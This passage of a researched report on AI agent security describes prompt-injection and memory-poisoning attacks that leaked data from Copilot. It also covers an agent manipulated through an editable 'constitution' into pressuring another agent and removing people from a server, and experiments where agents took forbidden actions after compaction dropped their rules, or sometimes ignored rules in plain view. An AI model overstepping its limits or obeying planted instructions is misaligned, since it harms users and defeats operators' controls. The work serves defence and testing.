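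Microsoft did not tell Rehberger what it had changed. He observed that prompt injection was still possible, but that Copilot no longer seemed to display links. The fix had apparently blocked the route for sending data out.

### EchoLeak and the route out

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In their attack, EchoLeak, an outsider sent an employee an email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, private data could go to the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

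*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) shows that the attack got past three safeguards. A classifier for injected instructions missed the email. A filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers missed one type of link. A browser rule blocked connections to unapproved sites but allowed a Microsoft service that could pass the request on. If any of the three had worked, the automatic leak would have failed.

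SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft classified this vulnerability as critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and found no evidence that attackers had used it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link that the filter had missed from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These options remove untrusted content instead of the way to send data out, but Copilot may then miss relevant information in those messages.

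Other routes for leaking data remained. Microsoft patched one in the personal version of Copilot in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Rehberger had reported another in the business version in October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in March 2026.

In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger explains why most fixes target external communication. Copilot reads private data and untrusted content by default, so the ability to send data out is the only one of the three conditions that Microsoft can realistically restrict. But the browser rule meant to restrict it varied with the application hosting Copilot and was often too permissive. He recommends an approach that Google and OpenAI use, in which an agent opens a web address on its own only if a search engine has already indexed it. An address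 newly created to carry stolen data would normally not be indexed. He expects this approach to prevent large leaks but not every small one.

### Memory across sessions and agents

Rehberger also attacked Copilot's long-term memory, which Microsoft had turned on by default. A hostile document could add a false memory, and he combined this with the new route out. After a user discussed one such document with Copilot, Copilot leaked passwords and codes that the user entered in later conversations. Microsoft reported this persistent version of the attack fixed in December 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory still created no audit log entries, so a company would have difficulty finding out when somebody had planted a false memory.

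The Rule of Two counts properties within a session, so it can miss attacks that carry over through memory. Suppose the office assistant reads strangers' email on Monday, with no access to customer files, and saves notes. On Thursday it works on customer files and sends email, but reads nothing from outside except those notes. Neither session has more than two properties, even if saving a note counts as changing state. But instructions that an attacker plants in the notes on Monday can still affect what the assistant does on Thursday. To catch this, the company has to treat the notes as untrusted input on Thursday, which brings that session's count to three.

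Few attackers seem to use this method so far. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that researchers have produced most of the demonstrations.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how planted instructions can change over time and reach other agents. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, virtual machines and access to Discord, a chat service. In the tenth case study, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. Because the researcher could still edit the document, they could later change Ash's instructions without touching its memory.

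The researcher added "holidays" when agents were to behave in particular ways. One required Ash to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the constitution, Ash sent a manipulative email to another agent, Flux. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. Ash also gave the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

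This is one demonstration, and the researchers prompted Ash at several points. Shapira and colleagues report that Jarvis received the link, but they do not report that it followed the document's instructions. The case shows how an outsider's instructions can reach a second agent, but it does not establish whether that agent would follow them.

In another case study, an agent refused cruder injections, including encoded text, instructions in a picture and fake administrator commands. Ash's instructions may have been more effective because they came from a document that Ash had helped write and had recorded in its own memory. A harness that protects its memory file from compaction to preserve rules such as Yue's also protects any instructions planted there. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that separating agents' memories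 and privileges may work better over time than filtering prompts.

### Defences in late 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. According to Willison's account, attackers who could adapt to each defence over many attempts succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. PIGuard did best against the automated attacks, but although it blocked every fixed attack, it let through 71% of the adaptive ones. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

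The companies' own figures for newer models are much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026. About 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user writes the hostile instruction, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, which reach the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, an attacker who sent 100 hostile emails would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

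Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation probably overstates the risk. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have passed that level after eight, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. Like refusal rates, these figures may not apply in other settings.

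Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, the next version was more robust to indirect attacks.

Willison considers even a defence that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 5%. This standard is reasonable for an assistant that can send out customer files, since one successful attack may be enough to leak them. For a chatbot whose worst outcome is a slanted summary, stopping 95% of attacks removes most of the harm.

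Retraining an agent on a larger collection of attacks can leave it easier to hijack than retraining it on a smaller one. Developers often harden agents by finding successful attacks with automated tools and retraining the model on them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of such tools by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. After retraining a version of the model on each collection, the researchers tried three new attacks on both versions. The most successful attack hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. The sample was small and the researchers had chosen the tasks because they were known weak spots, but the same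 pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents, blocked slightly more of one attack than PIPETTE did. But it also discarded information the agent needed, and the agent finished only 16% of its users' tasks.

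## Measuring whether two gaps compound

An incident can show that two gaps caused harm together, but not how often either would have caused it alone. When OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email, nobody had run the same agent on the same inbox with her instruction intact. To find out whether two gaps compound, a company has to run the same task with neither gap, with each gap alone, and with both, which statisticians call a 2×2 design.

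Suppose the company wants to know whether losing a rule (gap A) compounds with a delete tool that works without confirmation (gap B). Testers ask the office assistant to tidy an old project folder and tell it to ask before deleting anything. In two of the four conditions, they remove that rule partway through, as a bad summary would. The other two keep the rule. In one condition of each pair, the delete tool works immediately, and in the other it waits for an employee to click. The model, the files and the wording of the task stay the same. The testers run each condition many times, because a model may act differently each time, and count the runs in which the assistant deletes a file without permission.

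The interaction contrast combines the four failure rates:

interaction contrast = both − A alone − B alone + neither

The last term corrects for failures that happen even when both gaps are closed. Both single-gap rates include those failures, so subtracting the two rates removes them twice, and the formula adds them back once. A positive contrast means the gaps compound, and a negative one means they partly cancel out.

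The formula also works with the average cost per task, which is the better measure when a combination makes failures more expensive rather than more frequent. For the assistant that confused customers' names, the two gaps cost a cent and a half per task separately and about $2 together. If the exposure with neither gap is zero, the contrast is nearly $2.

### The rate to expect from independent gaps

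Adding the two rates overstates what two unrelated gaps would do together, because a run that fails for both reasons is still only one failed run. If gap A alone makes a share *a* of runs fail, gap B alone makes a share *b* fail, and the two act independently, then a run succeeds only if it escapes both. The expected failure rate is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

Toxicologists use the same formula for two poisons that act in different ways. Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, point out that the formula gives nearly the same result as addition when the risks are low. For rates of 1% and 2%, addition gives 3% and independence gives 2.98%. For rates of 30% and 40%, addition gives 70% and independence gives 58%. If the company then measured 65% with both gaps open, the interaction contrast would be −5 points, even though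 the failure rate would be 7 points higher than the independence formula gives. Both comparisons are worth reporting at high rates.

The formula assumes that no runs fail when both gaps are closed. If some do, the company should divide (1 − a)(1 − b) by the share of runs that succeed with both gaps closed, to avoid counting those failures twice.

Neither comparison suits two gaps that are two doses of the same problem. *Analysis of drug combinations* simulates a drug dose that produces 25% of the drug's full effect. Two such doses should produce 50% by addition, or about 44% by independence, but they produce 91% because the response rises steeply. Anyone who mistook the two doses for different drugs would see a strong interaction. Testers could make the same mistake with an agent's history. If email and search results each add 50,000 tokens, and the model's failure rate climbs steeply between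 50,000 and 100,000, the contrast will be large even though only the total length matters. The danger is real, but the company can reduce it by shortening whichever source is easier to shorten.

### A lost rule and a forbidden tool

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested the combination of a lost rule and a dangerous tool. The team, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, gave agents legitimate tasks in a simulated environment and varied three factors:

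- Goal pressure: the instructions add urgency, such as a release deadline, without giving the agent any new permissions.
- Constraint degradation: partway through the task, a summary replaces the agent's history and leaves out the rules.
- Unsafe opportunity: after the agent has taken the permitted steps, a tool for a forbidden action becomes available. The agent can still finish safely without it, for instance by asking for approval.

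Each factor was either present or absent, which makes eight conditions. The team ran each of five models five times on each of six tasks in every condition, for 1,200 runs. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, MiniMax-M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Hy4-preview and GLM-5.3-Flash. The tasks included sorting a mailbox, rearranging a calendar and recovering a missing file.

A program checked the state of the simulated environment and recorded a "loss of control" only when an agent had carried out a forbidden action with an external effect. Considering the action, or trying it and being blocked, did not count. A separate copy of Hy4-preview, one of the five models tested, also judged the runs without seeing the program's verdicts and agreed with 94.5% of them. In most of the disagreements, the agent had skipped a required step but done nothing forbidden.

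Averaging over goal pressure leaves a 2×2 table with 300 runs in each cell:

| | No tool for the forbidden action | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55.00% |

The interaction contrast is 55.00 − 0 − 9.33 + 0, or about 45.7 percentage points. If the gaps acted independently, the rate with both open would be 9.33%, so the 55.00% rate exceeds that prediction by the same amount.

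The two zeros in the table were inevitable because the violation can't occur without the tool. The informative comparison is between the two cells with the tool, where removing the rules raised the rate from 9% to 55%. Nobody could have predicted the size of that increase from the design.

All five models showed a large effect. Their contrasts, calculated from the published rates, range from 37 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 67 for MiniMax-M2.7. *SameFact* (2026), another 2×2 experiment, found less agreement among six models. It measured how strongly a safety fact influenced them while varying the framing of the decision and the choice of actions. Framing the decision as a checkpoint increased the influence in every model, by 8 to 29 points, but the interaction between the two factors differed from model to model. A company that changes models should therefore repeat the test.

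Goal pressure had a small and uneven effect. Across all 1,200 runs, it raised violations from 14.5% to 17.7%, but those rates include the 600 runs in which a violation was impossible. When the rules were missing and the tool was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. Four models broke the rules more often under pressure, by 10 to 27 points, while MiniMax-M2.7's rate fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Each of these single-model rates comes from only 30 runs.

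### What the experiment shows about cause

The 55% figure is how often agents broke a rule after the experimenters had deliberately removed it and the forbidden tool was available, so it does not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Chen's summarizers, by contrast, dropped rules without anyone telling them to. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a company would need to know how often its own summaries lose a rule and how often the agent could then do what the rule forbade. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of sessions lose a rule and that the forbidden tool is available in a fifth of those. If agents then broke the rule 55% of the time, about one session in 180 would end in a violation.

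The average effect of a gap also depends on how common the other gap is. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains that how strong a cause looks depends on how many people have the other conditions it needs. Removing the rules raised violations by an average of 22.8 points across the experiment, which is half of the contrast because half of the runs included the tool. If only a tenth had included it, the average effect would have been about 4.6 points, even if the agents behaved the same way in each condition.

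Deliberately removing the rules makes it possible to tell whether their loss causes failures, which might not be possible from a company's ordinary records. Sessions that lose a rule are usually long, and long sessions may involve harder tasks that go wrong for other reasons. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) illustrates this problem by comparing agents that had done different kinds of work before a compaction. One difference in the outcome shrank from −0.22 to −0.004 after adjustment for the task, the length of the earlier history and whether it was the first compaction.

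Testers need to control both factors. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a trial that assigns homeless adults at random to a housing programme. If the programme helps people with jobs more, the organisers know whom to offer it to. They don't know whether finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them, because having a job may only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a company that adds a delete tool to randomly chosen sessions can learn that the tool is more dangerous where a rule has been lost. It can't conclude that restoring the rule would help unless it also controls which sessions lose the rule.

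Ying and colleagues did control both, and added three follow-up tests. In the first, they gave the five models ten new tasks with high pressure, no rules and a forbidden tool. Agents broke the rules they hadn't been given in 62% of 250 runs. Across models, the rate ranged from 30% for Hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. Across tasks, it ranged from 20% for granting employees access to 100% for undoing a faulty software update.

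The team then repeated all 250 runs with the same tasks, pressure and tools, but left the rules in place. No agent broke a rule, so the true rate of rule-breaking on these tasks is probably below 1.5%.

In this comparison, agents with the rules also had their full history, while agents without them had a summary, so compaction itself might have caused some of the violations. The final follow-up separated the effect of compaction from that of the missing rules on four of the ten tasks. Agents whose summary included the rules broke them in none of 100 runs, while agents whose summary omitted the rules broke them in 87%. The missing rules therefore caused the violations, and compaction caused none when it preserved the rules.

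The 87% is higher than the 62% because the team chose four tasks with especially high failure rates and reused the earlier runs. On the other six tasks, the average was about 45%.

The wording of the summaries may also have raised the violation rates. In the software-update task, the operator had asked the agent to prepare a plan for undoing the update but not to carry it out. The summary without the rules omitted that prohibition, but it also described the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that the update could be undone directly. Putting the rules back into the same summary prevented the violations, so the conclusion that their absence caused the violations still holds. However, an agent whose summary still said "prepare a plan" might have broken the missing rule less often.

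### Adding risks and multiplying them

The interaction contrast compares the combined rate with a sum, but one can also compare it with a product, and the two methods can disagree. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for drinkers, 4 for smokers and 12 for people who do both. On the additive scale, smoking and drinking together cause 6 more cases than the sum of their separate effects. On the multiplicative scale, there is no interaction, because drinking multiplies the risk by 3, smoking multiplies it by 4, and both together multiply it by 12, the product of the two.

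The usual multiplicative measure is:

ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (A alone × B alone)

A value above 1 means the combined rate is higher than multiplication would predict. VanderWeele and Knol apply this measure to data on lung cancer, smoking and asbestos, where the two scales give opposite signs.

| Outcome | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Contrast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer per 100,000 a year: drinking (A), smoking (B) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | +6 | 1.00 |
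| Lung cancer: asbestos (A), smoking (B) | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.95% | 4.50% | +2.99 points | 0.78 |
| Broken rules: rules removed (A), tool available (B) | 0% | 0% | 9.33% | 55.00% | +45.67 points | undefined |

VanderWeele and Knol note that if two factors each have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Reporting that two gaps "interact" therefore means little without specifying the scale.

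The additive scale is more useful for deciding what to fix because it shows how many failures a fix would prevent. In the lung cancer data, removing asbestos exposure would prevent about 36 cancers among 1,000 smokers and 6 among 1,000 non-smokers. Ranking by risk ratio would put non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplies their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7. A company with time to protect only one group of agents would make the same mistake if it chose the group with the larger ratio.

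Epidemiologists sometimes know only the ratios. They can still find the sign of the additive contrast from the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = risk ratio for both − risk ratio for A − risk ratio for B + 1

Each risk ratio compares a group with people who have neither factor. For lung cancer, the RERI is 40.9 − 8.6 − 6.1 + 1, or about 27. The RERI equals the interaction contrast divided by the rate with neither factor, so it depends on that background rate. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which combining two factors adds 2 percentage points of risk beyond their separate effects, for both men and women. The RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, only because the men's background risk is twice as high. By the same arithmetic, if a combination of gaps adds the same number of failures to two AI models, the model with fewer background failures can have the larger RERI.

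Multiplication is still useful for gaps at successive stages of an attack. Suppose 1% of hostile emails get past the office assistant's filter and the assistant obeys 1% of those it reads, so 0.01% of attacks succeed. A weaker filter lets through 2% of hostile emails, and a weaker model obeys 5% of those it reads. The success rate is then 0.02% with only the weaker filter, 0.05% with only the weaker model and 0.10% with both. The contrast is positive, at 0.04 percentage points, so the gaps compound. But the ratio is exactly 1, because the model obeys the same share of the hostile emails it reads whichever filter the company uses. VanderWeele and Knol use the same figures for a disease with two stages to show that a positive contrast does not mean one cause changes how the other works. A ratio of 1 suggests, but does not prove, that two gaps act at separate stages. The reporting guideline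 *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither scale points to a particular mechanism.

### Zeros, floors and ceilings

Ratios fail when a cell is zero. For *The Missing Boundary*, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the RERI would require dividing by the failure rate with neither gap, which is zero. Analysts sometimes add half a failure to every cell to avoid this, which gives an RERI of 274. Adding a twentieth of a failure instead gives 2,740, so the RERI depends almost entirely on the correction. The additive contrast hardly changes.

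The two gaps still interact even though the ratio is undefined. Losing the rule had no effect without the tool and a large effect with it. VanderWeele and Knol call this pattern a pure interaction, and it counts as an interaction on any scale. Their example is a group of genetic variants that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers.

A rate near zero can also hide a problem if the test counts only actual harm. In the factorial experiment, agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait in 30.6% of runs but lost control in only 16.1%. Many of the agents that skipped a step did no harm because they had no tool that could cause it. A company that counted only harm would rate those agents as safe and might then give them such a tool.

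Low rates in every cell also make the contrast hard to interpret. In one of the six tasks, the forbidden action was editing the record of an evaluation. With the rules missing and the tool available, agents did this in only 4 of 50 runs, and three of the five models never did it. The contrast is 8 points, which might mean that the two gaps barely compound for this kind of action, or that the task gave the agents little reason to cheat.

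High failure rates also limit the contrast, because the rate with both gaps open can't exceed 100%. If each gap alone made 60% of runs fail and none failed with both gaps closed, the sum would be 120%. Even if every run failed with both gaps open, the contrast would be −20 points, as if the gaps partly cancelled out. Independence predicts 84%, so comparing the observed 100% with that prediction would still show the excess.

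The file-recovery task in *The Missing Boundary* reached this ceiling. Its 200 runs produced 78 violations, and at most 50 could have come from the cell with both gaps. At least 28 must therefore have come from agents that had the rules, and such agents committed exactly 28 violations in the whole experiment. So all 50 runs with both gaps failed, as did 56% of the runs with the tool and the rules. The contrast for this task is 44 points, the largest possible given that 56% failure rate.

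The published rates imply that, with the rules in full view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 fetched the file from a forbidden source in all ten of their runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in eight. The contrast on this task is zero for DeepSeek and MiniMax because the rule didn't stop them even when they could see it. Without that context, the zero could be misread as evidence that losing the rule doesn't matter. For Hy4-preview and GLM-5.3-Flash, which never broke the rule while they could see it, the contrast is 100 points. Restoring the rules prevented violations on the ten later tasks, but that finding would not have held on this one.

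### How many runs a test needs

An interaction usually takes more runs to measure than a single effect, because its estimate combines the random errors of four cells. Gelman (2023) calculates how many more in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With the same total number of runs, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large, so detecting it as reliably takes 4², or 16, times as many runs. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When that experiment does find a statistically significant interaction, it overestimates the size more than threefold on average.

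The penalty disappears when one factor has no effect without the other. The interaction is then twice that factor's average effect, so the same sample is enough for both. *The Missing Boundary* fits this case because removing the rules could have no effect without the tool. When a company knows in advance that a cell must be zero, it can use nearly all its runs on the other cells and keep a few to check that the test works.

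Most pairs of gaps are less clear-cut, and real failure rates are lower. Suppose the true rates are 0.5% with neither gap, 1% with either gap alone, and 3% with both. The contrast is then 1.5 points, and detecting it with 80% probability takes about 7,500 runs. Showing that the second gap raises failures from 1% to 3% when the first is already open takes about 1,500 runs.

To find out whether session length and tools compound, a company has to test the difference between a tool's effect in long sessions and its effect in short ones. A company with too few runs may instead test each pair of cells separately, find that the tool significantly raises failures in long sessions but not in short ones, and conclude that length and tools compound. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this bad reasoning, because the two effects may differ only by chance.

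Repeating the same few tasks also makes a result look more certain than it is. If all 1,200 runs in the factorial experiment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 45.7-point contrast would be about 39 to 52. But the runs came from only six tasks, whose contrasts were 8, 24, 44, 46, 62 and 90 points. Treating those six numbers as the sample widens the interval to roughly 16 to 76. A company can better predict how a pair of gaps will affect untested work by adding new tasks than by rerunning the old ones.

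## Why testing each part separately misses unsafe combinations

Measuring how two gaps interact can take thousands of runs, so a company may prefer to test each part of its system separately and combine the parts that pass. Telephone companies built software this way for decades and found that services that worked on their own could fail together.

### Telephone features that failed together

A telephone feature, such as call waiting or voicemail, is an addition to the basic service. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) write in *Feature Interaction* that developers usually build and test each feature in isolation. Their simplest example is a customer who has both call waiting and forwarding when busy. If a second call comes in during a conversation, call waiting should alert the customer and forwarding should send the caller to another number, but the system can't do both. Engineers call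 this a feature interaction, meaning that one feature changes how another behaves.

Some interactions between features defeat a protection. In an example from Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), Carol blocks calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call to Carol with Bob's number in place of Alice's, so Carol's phone rings. The blocking feature would pass its own test because it does block calls that arrive with Alice's number, and the forwarding feature would pass too. Only a test with both features on could reveal the failure.

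Email systems have the same problem. In another of Zave's examples, Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address, then turns on an automatic holiday reply, which goes out from his real address. In an example from *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021), the system receives an encrypted message and forwards it unencrypted, which could easily happen with the office assistant. An email system with only ten features had 27 interactions, according to *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011).

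Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, found specified interactions in 20 of the 28 possible pairs of eight common telephone features. Most pairs therefore needed a decision that nobody could make by looking at one feature. The 20 interactions are not a count of faults, because engineers had written down how those features should behave together, and Zave stresses that some interactions are useful. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) applies the same idea to systems built from several machine-learning models.

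### Agent updates that were safe alone

Some agents now update their own harness by saving lessons to memory, rewriting their standing instructions and adding tools. Each change affects later sessions. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two such updates could be safe separately but unsafe together.

They illustrate the problem with a rule that lets members of an authorised group access the bank accounts on a list. One update changes the agent's instructions to add Bob to the group. Another changes its memory to add an account called BoA to the list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to BoA, because he must be in the group and the account must be on the list, but the two together do.

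For each user request, the team tested a panel of four configurations: the original harness, each of two updates alone, and both updates together. A panel was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and let the agent do its task. The team counted a failure when the agent broke a safety rule with both updates but in none of the other three configurations. They generated the updates with published self-improvement methods and used no attacks.

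They also tested sets of three updates. A triple was eligible only if all seven smaller configurations passed: the original harness, the three single updates and the three pairs.

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Pairs that failed | Eligible triples | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | not tested |
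| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

A company that tested each update separately would have approved all 43 failing pairs, and one that also tested every pair would still have approved the 18 failing triples.

Separate tests were still worth running. On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 panels were ineligible because a failure had already occurred in the original harness or with a single update.

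The percentages don't estimate how often self-updating agents fail in practice, and Zhang and colleagues say this was not their aim. All the AgentDojo panels came from 11 updates and 60 versions of one task, calculating a refund. Every panel included the same tool update, so the 22 failures may come from only a few distinct problems. Agent Security Bench covered 47 tasks across ten kinds of agent and had a much lower failure rate. The study used only one model, Qwen3-32B, which is well behind the best current models. A stronger model might notice a dangerous combination, or might be better at exploiting it.

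Chance could also produce some of the failures. If a tool update causes a violation in 2% of runs, whatever else changes, it will usually pass when tested alone, and about 2% of the joint runs will then fail even if the updates don't interact. The team tried to rule this out by checking the agent's tool calls and their results for evidence that the violation depended on both updates.

A system's behaviour can change even when its parts stay the same. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents with fixed roles, such as regulator and risk manager, take turns assessing invented credit applications. They tried all 24 orders of the agents. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to more than 95% depending only on the order. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 59 points, so the exact size of the effect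 is uncertain. When the agents voted independently, their order made no difference. Testing each agent alone could not have revealed this effect, though the models studied are old.

### Checking combinations when they become active

Testing the whole harness after each update is better than testing the update alone, but it covers only the combinations that the test tasks use. Bob's authorisation and the BoA account could be in the harness together for months before a request involved both.

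Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that works while the agent is running. It keeps a map of the harness in which each point is one version of a memory, an instruction or a tool, and each link joins versions that might interact. The map is a hypergraph, so one link can join three or more points instead of only two as in an ordinary graph. The monitor needs this because some failures require three updates.

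When the harness changes, the monitor looks for possible links between the new version and nearby points on the map, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. During a task, the monitor tracks which versions are in use. Once a single decision involves every version in a link, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and can block it. In the example, the monitor would check the agent's action when a request involved both Bob's authorisation and the BoA account.

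The team compared the monitor with checking every action and with two earlier methods, SHE and HarnessLens. SHE retests the whole harness after an update, while HarnessLens tests only the changes likely to affect behaviour.

| Method | AgentDojo failures (of 157) | Agent-SafetyBench failures (of 11) | Agent Security Bench failures (of 1,243) | Seconds added per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 | 0 |
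| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17–34 |
| SHE | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77–138 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20–33 |
| Checking every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 81–140 |

The monitor let through at most 1.3% of eligible panels on any benchmark. It called the safety checker for 20% to 34% of actions, so it took about a quarter as much time as checking them all. Agents using the monitor completed their tasks on 55% to 63% of the panels, slightly more than with exhaustive checking. The comparison includes no completion rate for agents without a safety method, so the monitor's own effect on task success is unclear.

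The safety checker used the same definition of a violation that the benchmark used to count failures, an advantage a company would lack. The monitor decides when to check a combination, but someone still has to define what counts as unsafe. The team also chose how far the monitor searches its map by comparing settings on the AgentDojo panels that appear in the results, which may make its performance look slightly better than it is. A narrower search let through four failures instead of two, while a wider one still let through two and checked 48% of actions.

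### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system. He describes a system by its capabilities and by rules stating which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach by starting with that set and applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

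His smallest case has three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, of which only f is forbidden. In the supplier fraud described earlier, u1 is accepting new bank details, u2 is approving payments and f is paying a fraudster. The single rule is that u1 and u2 together produce f. The closures are short enough to compute by hand:

- From {u1}, the rule can't apply because u2 is missing. The closure is {u1}, which is safe.
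- From {u2}, the rule can't apply because u1 is missing. The closure is {u2}, which is safe.
- From {u1, u2}, the rule applies and adds f. Another pass adds nothing, so the closure is {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

If one agent has u1 and another has u2, each will pass a separate safety check, but together they can reach f. This can't happen when every rule has a single input, because one of the agents could then reach f alone and would fail its check.

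Computer scientists have long known that testing parts separately can miss unsafe combinations. Planning researchers use AND/OR graphs to represent outcomes that need several conditions, and security researchers study privilege escalation, in which an attacker combines minor permissions to gain a major one. Spera concedes that his result is "not a new mathematical observation" and that security research has covered such combinations for decades. He says his contribution is to state the problem precisely for AI agents and to build methods for auditing them. He also considers the proof's simplicity a strength, because it shows that improving the separate parts cannot remove the problem.

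His follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), strengthens the objection. It shows that his framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established database language built from if-then rules, and calls the underlying connection "classical".

Two of the further results in the first paper are wrong. Spera claims that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so that each adds no more to a large set than to a small one. But in the smallest case, u2 adds only itself to an empty set, and adds both itself and f to a set that already contains u1. Spera also claims that checking whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one member would make it safe, is coNP-complete. If that were true, no fast method could exist unless P equals NP. But Spera's own closure algorithm is fast, and a company can do the check by running it on the whole set and then again with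 each member removed, which takes 11 quick runs for a set of ten capabilities. These errors don't affect the main theorem.

The theorem's practical weakness is that somebody has to write the rules. If nobody at the company has realised that u1 and u2 together allow fraud, the closure of {u1, u2} will contain only those two capabilities, and the calculation will label the set safe. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using tasks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that rules with several inputs are common in agents' work, but not that the results are often dangerous. He has a commercial interest in the approach, since a provisional patent covers his methods.

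### Counting the combinations

A company that knows of 20 gaps has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to consider. In the example of low failure rates, detecting a contrast of 1.5 points takes 7,500 runs, or 1,875 for each of the four conditions. The pairs can share the condition with no gaps and the 20 conditions with one gap, so testing all 190 pairs to that standard takes 211 conditions, or about 396,000 runs. Adding the triples raises the total to about 2.5 million runs.

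Zhang and colleagues make a similar count for a harness made up of memory, instructions and tools. If each component has ten saved versions, there are 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 ways to pair versions of two components and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to combine versions of all three, for a total of 1,300 combinations. One new version of the memory adds 120 more: ten with an instruction version, ten with a tool version and 100 with one of each. An agent that updates itself daily would need those extra tests every day.

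Most combinations are harmless, so a company doesn't have to give them all the same attention. Calder and colleagues report that many telephone researchers preferred to filter out unlikely combinations first and save detailed analysis for the rest.

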